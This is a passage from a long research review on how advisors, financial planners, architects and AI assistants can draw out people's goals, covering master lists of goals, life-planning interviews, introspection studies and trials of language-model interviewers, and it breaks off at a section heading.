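An advisor can also ask what the client wants and then carry on as planned. In the 158 Australian consultations recorded for *Tailoring communication in consultations with women from high risk breast cancer families*, clinicians asked 69% of the women why they had come. But the expectations the women had reported in a questionnaire before the visit made little difference to what happened. Half of those who had not expected to discuss their breast cancer risk discussed it anyway, and women who wanted reassurance were no more likely to get it. Only the contraceptive pill and the effect of cancer risk on having children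 came up more often with women who expected to discuss them. The clinicians may not have seen the questionnaires, so part of the mismatch could come from wishes the women never voiced.

An advisor can record a client's answer and still lose what matters in it. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, studied a British trial of longer check-ups for people with at least three long-term conditions. A nurse asked about the patient's most important health problems and printed an agenda, which a doctor then used to agree a plan with the patient. The nurses recorded a main problem for 99% of the patients they saw, but they often translated it into medical language. When one patient said they could no longer take naproxen, a painkiller, because it upset their stomach, the nurse wrote "gastric problems", which would not tell a doctor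 that the patient had lost their pain relief.

Most of the plans then consisted of actions that the doctor suggested. One doctor complained that patients wanted to talk about a bad cold or a dead cat instead of their diabetes. The check-ups did not improve patients' quality of life, but this was a weak test because only 49% of patients received both planned reviews. Patients did find their care more centred on them, which the researchers attribute partly to the nurse asking about their concerns first. People may therefore feel better about a session that opens with their concerns, even when the plan is mostly the doctor's.

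### What an assistant can copy

This evidence comes from people talking in clinics, so applying it to AI assistants takes some judgement, but the wording is easy to copy. If a user asks for a plan to retire at 60, an assistant could reply: "I can work out how much you need to save, when to draw your pension and what tax you'd pay. What do you most want to settle, and what else should the plan take into account?" These two sentences cover the purpose, a proposed agenda, the open question and the first "what else".

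Asking in writing may help people raise concerns they find hard to say aloud. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form that patients filled in before seeing their doctor. One woman with lupus had worried that a pain in her side came from her liver, but hesitated to say so because she did not want to seem to be telling the doctor what to know. Being asked on the form made such concerns easier for patients like her to raise. However, the form had specific questions about patients' problems, so this finding does not show that a single open question in a text box would work as well.

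The second "what else" is harder for an AI assistant to copy. The invented client spoke about her sister after a pause, while someone sat opposite her and waited. A user who has already answered once can type "that's all" without thinking, and may take a repeated question to mean that the first answer wasn't saved. An assistant would probably do better to start work and ask again when it has something to show.

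Most of contracting is unnecessary when someone wants a quick answer. Someone who asks how to convert a recipe to metric units knows why they came, and there is no 40-minute session to plan. If they want something else, they can ask right away, whereas a genetic counseling client might have to wait for another appointment. The assistant should answer and be ready to change direction. The usual closing invitation, "let me know if you have any questions", resembles the version that worked worst for doctors, because it asks for questions instead of concerns and comes at the end.

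The opening matters more when an assistant is about to work alone for hours, because the user will not be there to mention the pregnancy halfway through. The assistant has to apply what the user said earlier without being reminded, which the models that Tsaknakis and colleagues tested often failed to do. It also hears only from the person typing, so it cannot turn to a quiet husband, but it can ask who else the decision affects.

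## Prompting with a list of common goals

Asking "what else?" still relies on the client's memory. A master list, like the ones the business students went through, lets the client recognise a goal instead of recalling it. *Goals-Based Financial Planning* (Sin, Murphy and Lamas, 2019) tested a version designed for financial planners.

### The procedure in financial planning

The client first names three investment goals without help and ranks them. The planner mixes these three, in random order, into a master list of 17 goals. The client then ranks the combined list by importance. If a goal from the master list ranks above the client's own first choice, the planner can ask about it.

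Some of the 17 goals are conventional, such as buying a house or paying for children's college. Others a client might not think of as investment goals or might hesitate to mention, such as being better off than their peers or not becoming a financial burden on their family. Retirement appears in several forms (retiring early, relocating, feeling financially secure) because most people name it but mean different things by it.

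A list can only remind clients of goals that its author thought of. The couple who told their planner that they wanted to retire at 60 would find "to retire early" and "to stop working and do something I love", but nothing about keeping a job but giving up the commute. The partner who likes the job might rank early retirement highly because it is the closest match on the list. A planner can reduce this risk by leaving blank lines and asking what is missing.

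### What changed when people saw the list

Sin and colleagues ran the procedure as an online survey in 2018, using a panel that represents American households. Of the 409 non-retired adults who took part, the researchers dropped 102 who had not finished, had taken too long or had not answered seriously. After weighting to match the population, 26% of the remaining 307 put a different goal first once they had seen the list. About half changed at least one of their top two goals, and about 73% changed at least one of their top three. A program grouped similar answers so that rewording a goal did not count as changing it. For example, someone who first wrote "retirement" and then chose feeling secure in retirement counted as unchanged.

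Some vague goals became more specific. Before weighting, 81 people had changed their first goal, and 22 of them had started with "grow wealth" or "save more". Of the ten who started with "grow wealth", one switched to leaving an inheritance, one to starting a business and one to retiring early, and each of these needs a different plan. But four of the ten chose "to feel secure about my finances now", which is not much easier to plan for. The planner learns why the client wants the money but still has to ask how much would be enough.

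The 26% is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group. Some people would probably have changed their order if they had ranked their own three goals again a few minutes later. Adding 17 goals to the original three also makes some change likely because there are more goals to rank. If each listed goal has a 2% chance of outranking a person's first choice, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29%. If each has a 5% chance of outranking the third choice, the chance that at least one does is 58%. Small errors of judgement across 17 goals could therefore produce much of the result. Participants could name only three goals at the start, so a goal that moved up from the list may have been one they already had in mind as their fourth.

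Some of the changes look like different descriptions of the same goal. Of the eight people who moved away from emergency savings, four chose feeling secure about their finances now, which is what emergency savings are for. Other changes could do harm. About 15% of participants named paying off debt, which was not on the master list. Sin and colleagues suggest that people who then ranked something else first were correcting a misconception, because paying off debt and investing are alternatives. But one of the ten who moved away from debt put a dream vacation first, and a planner who relied on that ranking might neglect an expensive credit card balance.

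The researchers' main reservation is that nobody was making a real decision with real money. They also had a commercial interest in the result. All three had worked for Morningstar, an investment research firm that sells planning tools to advisors and offered the master list on its website. The procedure is still quick enough to be worth trying, since the median participant finished in 8.4 minutes. A planner should treat a changed ranking as a reason to ask a question, because the study gives no grounds for thinking that the second ranking is truer than the first.

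### Ranking a long list

Putting 20 goals in order is hard work, so Sin and colleagues used a second study to test an alternative called best-worst scaling. It shows people a few goals at a time and asks only which is the most important and which the least. In this study, 367 people each went through 25 rounds of four goals drawn at random from the 17. That makes 100 showings, so each goal appeared about six times. Its score is

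(times picked as most important − times picked as least important) ÷ times shown.

If a goal appears six times, and the client picks it as most important four times and least important once, its score is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near zero can mean that the client never picked the goal, or that they picked it as most important about as often as least important.

Another 362 people simply ranked the 17 goals. The average orders from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical orders. Both groups put financial security now, financial security in retirement and not burdening the family in the top three. Almost all the disagreement was over two goals. The best-worst scaling group put caring for aging parents ninth and a dream vacation fourteenth, while the simple ranking group put them fourteenth and seventh. Sin and colleagues speculate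 that a long list may overwhelm people and make short-term pleasures look more attractive, but conclude that simple ranking is good enough.

That conclusion is safer for a survey than for an individual client. Different people used the two methods, and two groups can have similar averages even if many people in them would have ordered their goals differently under the other method. A planner could start with simple ranking and then ask a few best-worst questions about goals the client may have to choose between, such as the parents and the vacation.

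### What to try before showing the list

The goals people forget tend to cluster in certain categories, and an advisor can use this pattern. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, sorted the objectives on each master list from their earlier data into four categories. In the first business-school study, participants had named an average of 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best, compared with the 1.8 expected if forgetting had been random. In the category they covered worst, they had named 0.6 instead of the expected 1.4. So a client who begins with one kind of goal tends to keep naming goals of that kind.

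Bond and colleagues then tested whether a better form would help. They had 158 business students use one of three forms to list their objectives for choosing a school, then go through a master list.

| Form | Objectives listed (average) | Further objectives recognised on the master list (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Five category names, such as "personal costs" | 12.7 | 7.9 |
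| Four sample objectives | 10.5 | 10.8 |

The figure of 10.5 is adjusted for the samples that students would probably have thought of anyway. Category names did better than samples on both measures. Compared with blank lines, category names led to longer lists but didn't reduce the number of objectives missed. The researchers interpret this to mean that the lists were more specific but no more complete. The samples may have narrowed the students' attention too much. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. Three of the four samples concerned reputation or rankings, so a more varied set might have done less harm.

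A warning that something is missing seems to help more. In another experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then had a chance to add more. Bond and colleagues varied how they asked:

| Request | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, after a warning that most people miss over half | 2.8 | 88% |
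| Warning, and a target of three more | 3.1 | 87% |
| Warning, and a target of six more | 3.9 | 94% |
| Warning, and a target of nine more | 4.9 | 87% |
| Warning, and four category names | 3.6 | 81% |

The warning also told students that the missing objectives usually matter as much as the others and that most people can find more with a little effort. Category names made no reliable further difference once students had read the warning. No group in this experiment saw sample objectives, so the experiment does not show directly that a warning works better than samples. Students rated the objectives they added about as highly as their first ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), although a target may push people to write down trivial ones.

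A planner could tell a client, "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them the first time. Can you think of four more?" The researchers suggest a target that would roughly double the list. If a master list existed, they would show it only after the client had run out of ideas. They would still use it because students went on to recognise many more objectives even after the best prompts. In the financial planning procedure, the client stops after three goals. Asking for as many as possible before showing the list would make it clearer which goals the list had added.

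### Whether a list reveals goals or plants them

A listed goal that a client ranks first may, like the students' ticks, be newly constructed rather than remembered. In their 2008 internship study, Bond and colleagues checked whether students would approve of anything they were shown. They added mentoring other employees to the ticked objectives that each student rated, though it was not on the master list and no student had mentioned it. It averaged 2.9 out of 9, less than half the average for objectives students had recognised. In the second business-school study, students ranked their top ten objectives after a week's delay. Recognised objectives had an average rank of 5.8, only slightly behind the 5.1 for those students had named themselves. If the list had only sparked a passing interest, the gap might have been larger by then.

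Neither result rules out the possibility that lists plant goals in clients' minds. Students were unlikely to adopt the mentoring objective because they saw it only after they had finished choosing, and few of them would have expected to mentor anyone on a summer internship. A client who had adopted a plausible goal from a list would rate it as highly as one who already had it. A better experiment would add a plausible goal to half the clients' lists and ask everyone a month later, without any list, what they wanted. None of the published experiments on master lists described here did this.

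An advisor can still look for signs that a goal is the client's own. A client who ranks caring for aging parents highly and has already looked up the cost of a care home almost certainly had that goal before seeing the list. If a client brings up a goal at the next meeting without the list in view, and adds details that weren't on it, the goal is probably theirs. If they don't bring it up, the advisor learns less, because a client who forgot a real goal before seeing the list can forget it again.

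A goal that a client first gets from the list may still be worth having. Someone who had never thought of starting a business might see it there and want it from then on. The advisor should avoid building an irreversible plan around a goal that new. The advisor should also consider who wrote the list, since a firm that sells college savings plans has a reason to include college fees.

### Lists written by language models

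Nobody has prepared a master list for most personal decisions, but a language model can write one in seconds. Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*. They started with six published sets of objectives that decision analysts had developed for organisations and policymakers. For each of the same decisions, they had GPT-4o mini write one list from a one-sentence request and another from a detailed request. They then rated the 12 resulting lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities.

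Most of the individual objectives were sound. The median rating was 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as a whole were much weaker, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Nearly all contained 20 objectives, and many of these mattered only as a means to another objective on the list. A short response time in a self-driving car, for instance, matters because it makes the car safer.

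Redundancy is a serious flaw if an organisation scores its options against every objective on a list. It matters less if the list is meant to remind a client of possible goals, because the client can skip repeated items. Omissions are worse in such a list, because the client can't recognise a goal that isn't on it. The lists for evacuating a large building omitted the risk to rescuers, and those for self-driving cars omitted speed and comfort.

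Better instructions helped only a little. The detailed request explained what makes a good set of objectives and asked the model to leave out means objectives, but it improved 15 of 54 ratings and lowered six. For two of the decisions, the researchers also gave the model techniques for thinking of objectives and then an expert's criticism of its first attempt. This cut the lists to six objectives and made them much less redundant. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 for one decision and fell from 5 to 4.5 for the other.

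Ralph Keeney, who developed the original objectives for building evacuation, told the researchers that both of the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create" but not good enough for a proper analysis. *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX* similarly found ChatGPT and DeepSeek useful for collecting and organising criteria but not for carrying out a whole decision analysis.

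These results may understate what an assistant could do for a client today. GPT-4o mini was a small model, since overtaken by others, although Simon and Siebert saw broadly the same pattern with larger models of the time. The researchers left out personal decisions because people's priorities differ too much for a single reference list. The model's most complete lists were for energy decisions at the US Department of Defense, whose goals appear in public documents. People have also written a great deal about what they want from retirement or a new house, so a model might cover those subjects better than it covers building evacuation.

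A model can also tailor the list to the client, which a printed worksheet cannot do. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the user eight options for a decision, has them keep three, and then proposes up to six criteria that might explain the choice. The user can delete, add and sort criteria. For each one they keep, the tool offers narrower meanings, so that "research acumen" in a job candidate might become published work or experimental design. This could help clients clarify vague goals as well as recall forgotten ones. In trials with 11 people, though, users often thought of new criteria while looking at options and had forgotten most of them by the time the tool prompted them for criteria. The trials did not measure whether anyone ended up with better criteria.

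### Whether AI lists narrow what people want

If many people get their lists from the same few models, they may all be reminded of the same goals. A planner's incomplete list affects only that planner's clients, while a popular assistant could repeat an omission to millions of people. The evidence on this narrowing is indirect, because it comes from studies in which models did something other than list goals.

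*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that people's choices became less varied when language models chose for them. Personalising the models preserved more of the differences between people but narrowed the range of each person's own choices. A tailored list of goals could likewise narrow a client's choices if it mostly reflects what the client has already said. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, had 486 people think of new uses for car sensors. When a model rewrote their ideas, the ideas improved but became more alike, and people felt less ownership of them. When the model asked questions instead, the ideas also improved, without either drawback.

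People can also feel less attached to goals that a model writes for them. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Half then wrote three goals for themselves, while the others retyped three that GPT-5.2 had written based on what they wrote about their year. The model's goals were more specific and measurable. But when asked whether each goal reflected what they truly wanted, people who wrote their own goals rated them 6.3 out of 7 on average, while those given the model's goals rated them 4.9. Two weeks later, 332 people returned. Among them, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two, compared with 47% of those given the model's.

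This was more restrictive than a master list, because participants had to accept all three goals and could not edit them. People who wrote their own goals may also have picked things they were about to do anyway. Still, the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their own abilities than among those with high confidence. If clients who struggle to say what they want also tend to lack confidence, ready-made goals could suit them worst.

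Examples from a model seem to do less than follow-up questions to make people's goals specific. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots that helped 543 people set a personal goal. One took users through fixed steps with general examples, and their goals averaged 2.7 out of 4 for specificity. Replacing those examples with three tailored by GPT-4o made no significant difference (2.6). Asking follow-up questions whenever something was missing raised the average to 3.4. The ratings covered only whether a goal had a deadline and a measurable result, so a precise goal that the user did not really want could still have scored 4.

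The timing of the list probably matters as well. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), people making investment decisions often felt that an AI's recommendations came too early and took away the chance to think for themselves. Simon and Siebert also advise people to brainstorm before they consult a model, so that its list does not anchor them.

An assistant can follow the order that Bond and colleagues recommend. If a user asks for help planning their retirement, it can ask what they want from retirement, mention that most people miss about half of their goals at first, and ask for a few more. It would show a list only after that, with goals from several categories, including some less common ones, and ask which do not apply and what is missing. It should also record which goals the user named before seeing the list, so it can check the others again before acting on them.

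## Asking what lies behind a stated goal

A master list can remind a client of a goal, but it doesn't show why the client wants it. Two clients who rank early retirement first may need different plans if one wants to escape a bad manager and the other wants to look after a parent. Some financial planners learn these reasons through long, open-ended interviews, an approach they call life planning.

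### The life-planning interview

The best-known version comes from George Kinder, who founded an institute that trains planners to use it. His website, quoted by the personal finance blog Get Rich Slowly in *George Kinder* (2009), describes finding a client's deepest goals through "structured and non-judgmental inquiry". The inquiry is built around three questions.

The planner first asks how the client would live, and what they would change, if they had enough money for the rest of their life. The planner then asks what the client would do if a doctor told them they had five to ten years left but would feel well throughout. Finally, the planner asks the client to imagine having one day left, and to say what they missed, who they never became and what they never got to do.

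The order matters because each question leaves the client with fewer options than the one before. The first removes money as an obstacle, so it can bring out many wishes, including some that aren't serious. The second limits the client's time, so they have to choose among those wishes and may notice that their present life leaves no room for the important ones. In the third, the client has no time left to act and can only say what they regret. Since the client is not actually dying, the planner can still help with whatever comes up.

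Planners trained by Kinder usually ask these questions without warning, because clients may then give unrehearsed answers. Others send the questions a few days ahead, which gives couples time to think separately before hearing each other's answers. Kiplinger's *I Thought My Retirement Was Set* contrasts Kinder's approach with the usual retirement questions, such as whether the client has saved enough. Planners often ask those before anyone knows what kind of retirement the client wants.

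### From means to ends

The goal a client names in answer to any of these questions may still be a means to something else. Ralph Keeney, who interviewed the Seagate executives, distinguishes means objectives from fundamental objectives. A means objective matters because it helps achieve another objective. *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) defines a fundamental objective as the reason for caring about the decision at all. Keeney's MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who write them usually concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant, but the public cares about health, visibility and jobs.

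The simplest way to find what lies behind a stated goal is to keep asking why. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), a blog post, quotes a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that recommends asking "Why is that important?" to move towards fundamental objectives. Asking "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back to the means.

Suppose a 55-year-old client says she wants to retire at 60 instead of 65. The planner asks why that matters to her, and she says she would have her weekdays free. The planner asks why she wants them free. She explains that her mother has Parkinson's disease and lives two hours away, so they see each other only every other Sunday. When the planner asks what more time together would mean to her, the client says that this is her mother, who may not know who she is in five years.

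Retiring at 60 would give her this time five years too late, so the planner asks how else she could get it. She could work three days a week for the next three years, or take a year of unpaid leave, and then work until 65 as before.

The client takes home $65,000 a year, spends $50,000 and saves $15,000. The simplest measure of each plan's cost is the take-home pay she gives up. This ignores investment returns, changes in tax rates and any effect on her pension.

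| Plan | Pay given up | Free weekdays | When they start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire at 60 | 5 × $65,000 = $325,000 | 1,300 | In five years |
| Three-day week for three years | 3 × 40% × $65,000 = $78,000 | 312 | Now |
| One year of unpaid leave | $65,000 | 260 | Now |

A free weekday costs $250 under all three plans. The three-day week costs less in total because it gives her fewer free days, and it is the better plan because she gets them while her mother can still enjoy them. It also changes how she should invest. Her pay would fall by $26,000 a year, $11,000 more than she saves, so she would have to draw $33,000 from savings over three years. She should keep that money in cash, whereas if she were planning to retire at 60, she might have locked it in a retirement account or put it into shares.

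The planner should check that the chain hasn't left anything out, perhaps by asking, "If your mother were well, would you still want to stop at 60?" If the client says yes, early retirement serves some other purpose too, and the part-time plan would meet only part of what she wants.

It can be hard to know when to stop asking why, but an advisor can reasonably stop at the last answer that still helps to choose between options. The client could go on to say that she wants to be a good daughter, and then that she wants to be happy, but happiness gives a planner almost nothing to work with. A LessWrong summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* points out that an end in one decision can be a means in another, and recommends matching the options to the objective. If the objective is time with her mother, the options should include everything that affects it, such as moving house, not just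 different savings rates.

Once the client has named the end, the planner should stop scoring plans on the means. According to an article on pipelines in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, scoring options on both the means and the end counts the same benefit twice. A planner would make this mistake by giving a plan points for early retirement and further points for time with the client's mother.

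### Evidence from planners and their clients

The evidence for Kinder's three questions consists of accounts from people who use or teach them. The surveys about life planning in general don't test his questions. *The Efficacy of Life Planning Communication Tasks* (Anderson and Sharpe, 2008) acknowledges that the earlier evidence for the approach was anecdotal.

*Specific Elements of Communication That Affect Trust and Commitment* (Sharpe, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) gave the first report of a 2006 survey of 554 financial planners and 128 of their clients. Clients who strongly agreed that their planner had used a systematic process to clarify their values were about 3.2 times more likely than those who merely agreed to feel strongly that they had no interest in changing planners. They were also about 4.2 times more likely to feel strongly that they followed all of the planner's recommendations.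 Clients who said the planner had helped them identify meaningful goals were more committed too, but the link between this help and trust narrowly missed statistical significance.

These comparisons can't show that the interviews caused the loyalty, because a client who likes her planner may strongly agree with every favourable statement about him.

Anderson, Sharpe and colleagues (2022), in *Developing & Maintaining Client Trust & Commitment in a Rapidly Changing Environment*, repeated the survey in 2021 and again found that these practices went with trust and commitment. But far fewer clients now said that their planners used them:

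| Statement | Planners, 2006 | Clients, 2006 | Planners, 2021 | Clients, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner helps the client identify meaningful goals | 59% | 74% | 80% | 49% |
| The planner uses a systematic process to clarify values | 59% | 89% | 68% | 60% |
| The planner tries to learn the client's attitudes to money | 96% | 97% | 80% | 53% |

In the first row, the planners' figures for 2006 and 2021 are not directly comparable, because the 2006 version asked them about using "a goal-setting process". The 2021 gap between planners and clients is still striking, because the planners chose which clients to invite and were unlikely to pick dissatisfied ones. Many planners may think they are uncovering their clients' goals when the clients haven't noticed them doing so. Clients also seemed less convinced that it matters. In 2021, 84% of planners agreed that they must understand a client's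 values before they can give effective advice, but only 49% of clients did.

*The Science of Building Trust and Commitment in Financial Planning* (McCoy, Machiz and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 435 clients in the same project, testing a model in which several features of the relationship lead to trust. The strongest predictor of trust was "shared values", a scale that includes whether the planner tries to understand the client's values. Its standardised coefficient was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for communication skills. But clients answered all the questions at the same time, so trust could equally have come first and made them willing to talk about their values. The model also fitted the data poorly on one standard measure.

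Loyalty is an imperfect measure because a client can trust a planner who has misunderstood her. None of these surveys measured whether life planning led to plans that suited clients better. To test that properly, researchers could randomly assign clients to a life-planning interview or an ordinary one, then ask them a few years later whether they were glad of what the plan had given them. The people behind the surveys also had a stake in the results. Anderson founded Money Quotient, an organisation that promotes life planning, and the insurer Allianz Life sponsored the 2021 report.

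### When people invent reasons

An advisor who asks why a client wants something assumes that the client knows. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people often can't observe the mental processes behind their own choices. They proposed that people instead explain a choice using general theories about what would plausibly cause it. The explanation is right if the real cause is an obvious one, but otherwise it is wrong and sounds just as convincing.

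People can also fail to notice that their views have changed. In an experiment by Bem and McConnell that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely tended to move towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Similarly, a client who formed a goal during an interview could sincerely say she had always had it.

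Giving reasons can even lead to worse choices. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

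Of the women who had not given reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. When a researcher phoned about 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of a humorous poster is easier to put into words than that of a Monet, and that the women who wrote reasons came to prefer what they could explain, but their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall.

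This was a small experiment about a trivial choice. But the effect seemed weaker among women who had taken more art courses, which is a problem for advisors because their clients are usually new to the decision. An earlier paper, *Thinking too much* by Wilson and Schooler (1991), found that students who analysed why they liked different strawberry jams agreed less with experts than students who didn't.

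Recent evidence on introspection is more favorable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants each made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, such as size or traffic for a home. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

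People might have worked out their weights by looking back at their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a person's choices and paid them for accuracy. The observers were less accurate than the people themselves, so people seem to know something about their weights that their choices don't show. Individual accuracy still ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and not all studies agree. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 participants stated top priorities that matched those in their choices.

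Morris and colleagues gave people a far easier task than a life planner does. Their participants knew to pay attention to how they were choosing, had just made 100 similar choices, and only had to rate attributes the researchers had listed. The client with the sick mother has never retired before and has to supply the reason herself. Caring for a parent is also a respectable, plausible reason that people might give if they didn't know why they wanted to stop working.

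### What to ask instead of why

A planner can still use the chain of questions, because "why" can mean either "what caused this?" or "what would this lead to?" Wilson and colleagues asked people what caused their liking for a poster, while Keeney asks what a goal would lead to. A client may well know what she would do with a free Tuesday without knowing why she dislikes her job, so the planner can ask, "What would that let you do?" Kinder also asks what the client would do or miss, without demanding an explanation, though a client can easily give a noble answer about an imaginary life.

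Interviewers usually deal with this by asking first about things that happened. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) cites textbooks on qualitative research for the practice of moving from concrete experiences to feelings, and then to general reflections. A planner could ask the client about the last time she took a day off to see her mother, and what she did with her last free week. If she spent the week redecorating, the planner can ask about that. People misremember episodes too, but a planner can check an episode against a calendar or a bank statement. The textbooks give this advice for collecting good research data, so whether it produces plans that clients are happier with remains untested.

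Wilson and colleagues add that paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to disrupt it in the same way. So a planner might ask how the client feels on the drive home from her mother's house, without asking why. Waiting may also help, since the women's usual taste in posters seemed to return within weeks. The planner could wait a month and ask whether the plan still appeals to the client before she cuts her hours. Asking her to justify it again would probably not help, since Wilson and colleagues mention another study in which analysing reasons four times changed people's attitudes about as much as doing it once.

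Some people who advise financial planners prefer to rely less on open questions. Ryan Murphy, who helped develop the master list for planners, told a Financial Planning Association podcast that planners "should be skeptical" of what clients say their goals are. Murphy worked for Morningstar, whose *Why advisers should operate as financial coaches* (2019) suggests asking clients why they want to build wealth but warns that open questions may not be enough. Morningstar was promoting its own list at the time, but the results from Morris and colleagues give the idea some support. People may be better at judging how much a named reason matters than at coming up with the reason themselves. An advisor could therefore let the client give her own reasons for retiring early, then suggest a few other possible ones.

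### Interviews led by a language model

A life-planning interview takes a lot of a planner's time, while a language model can ask open questions at almost no cost. Guven and colleagues directly compared human and model interviewers by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text chat with one or the other. Each chat covered one occasion when the student had needed help with their studies and got it, and another when they had needed help but not asked. Both interviewers used the same guide and could add follow-up questions.

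| Average per interview | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Length of each answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Total length of answers (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The model collected 65% more text in a similar time, mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, while the humans took 39. It also got through more of the guide. The researchers dropped a planned third topic because the human interviewers rarely reached it. It is less clear whether the model went as deep. The differences in answer length and specificity were not statistically significant, but with so few students, answers to the human interviewers could still have been up to about 0.7 points more specific.

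The skipped questions suggest that some students tired of the model, which often used every follow-up the guide allowed. They may also have felt less awkward about refusing a machine, or treated the chat more like a survey. On the first day the model repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

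It was not hard for the model to do well in this comparison, because the human interviewers had some training but were not experts, and the interviews were typed, so they could not hear tone of voice or see facial expressions. However, the model had only 7 billion parameters and was far weaker than the assistants people use now. A current model would probably ask better questions, but it would not necessarily stop at the right point. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of spoken interviews with 15 people, recommends better control over how deeply a model probes and less formulaic ways of showing that it is listening.

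The evidence favors the models a little more when they are compared with fixed forms. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, rates them at least as good as automated phone surveys at administering a questionnaire. They can also explain a question when asked and choose the next one based on the meaning of an open answer. The review cites two studies suggesting that a model's follow-up questions can deepen people's answers. Similarly, in the experiment by Schimpf and colleagues, follow-up questions made personal goals more specific than fixed steps did. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) is more cautious, recommending AI interviewers for short, focused, low-risk interviews. It notes that the experience it reports doesn't show whether the answers are as rich as those a human interviewer would get.

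An interview about a dying parent takes time and carries risk, and all of these were research interviews, in which nobody had to act on the answers. An assistant could still borrow part of the method. If a user asks for a plan to retire at 60, it could ask what they would do with the time and how they fit that into their life now. The user might mention the mother after just those two questions, and the assistant could then work out the cost of a three-day week as well as the cost of retiring. If the user says they only want the retirement figures, the assistant should provide them without asking why again.

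## Writing a brief that exposes conflicts between goals

Prompts, master lists and interviews tend to lengthen a client's list of goals, which makes it more likely that some of them will conflict. A financial planner's client can want both early retirement and a second home for years before having to choose, but an architect's client has to choose before construction starts. Architects therefore write the client's goals into a brief and check whether the budget covers them all.

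The best-known method for doing this comes from the American firm Caudill, Rowlett and Scott, whose partners developed it through work with their clients. William Peña, one of the firm's founders, wrote the first edition of its manual in 1969, and by 1973 a section of the American licensing exam for architects was based on it. The current edition is *Problem Seeking* (Peña and Parshall, 2012). According to WBDG, some architecture schools stopped teaching the subject in the 1980s and 1990s, when they became more interested in the form of buildings than in their users.

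### Five steps and four considerations

The person who writes the brief works through five steps:

| Step | What the brief-writer finds out |
|---|---|
| Goals | What the client wants to achieve, and why |
| Facts | What is already known or fixed |
| Concepts | How the client wants to achieve the goals |
| Needs | How much money and space the project requires, and what quality |
| Statement of the problem | The main conditions the design must meet, and its general direction |

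A concept at this stage is a way of organising the building, not yet a design for it. For example, each department might have its own copier instead of sharing a central copying room.

The steps can overlap or change order. Clients often arrive with a list of rooms and a budget, which belong under needs, so the brief-writer has to work back from these to the goals. The only fixed step is the problem statement, which must come last. Peña and Parshall want the brief-writer and the designer to write it together, though they admit few practitioners write one at all.

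At each step, the brief-writer covers four considerations. Function concerns the people in the building, their activities and how these relate. Form concerns the site, the surroundings and the quality of the construction. Economy includes the initial budget and the cost of running the building over its life. Time covers the history of the place, its present state and expected changes.

Crossing the steps with the considerations gives a grid of 20 cells. In an invented brief for a school, three of them might read:

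| Cell | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goals, function | Every pupil should have an adult at school who knows them well, because quiet pupils now get overlooked |
| Facts, time | The school has 420 pupils and expects 500 within ten years |
| Concepts, function | Divide the school into four houses, each with its own common room |

Comparing cells can reveal problems that no single cell shows. Each house would start with 105 pupils and grow to 125, which would make it harder for the staff to know everyone. Four common rooms may also take more space than one. According to WBDG, every goal should have a strategy for achieving it, and a goal without one either matters little or needs more discussion.

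An empty cell can remind the brief-writer to ask about something, but it may not make the list of goals more complete. When Bond and colleagues gave their students category names, the students wrote longer lists but not more complete ones.

### What the arithmetic brings out

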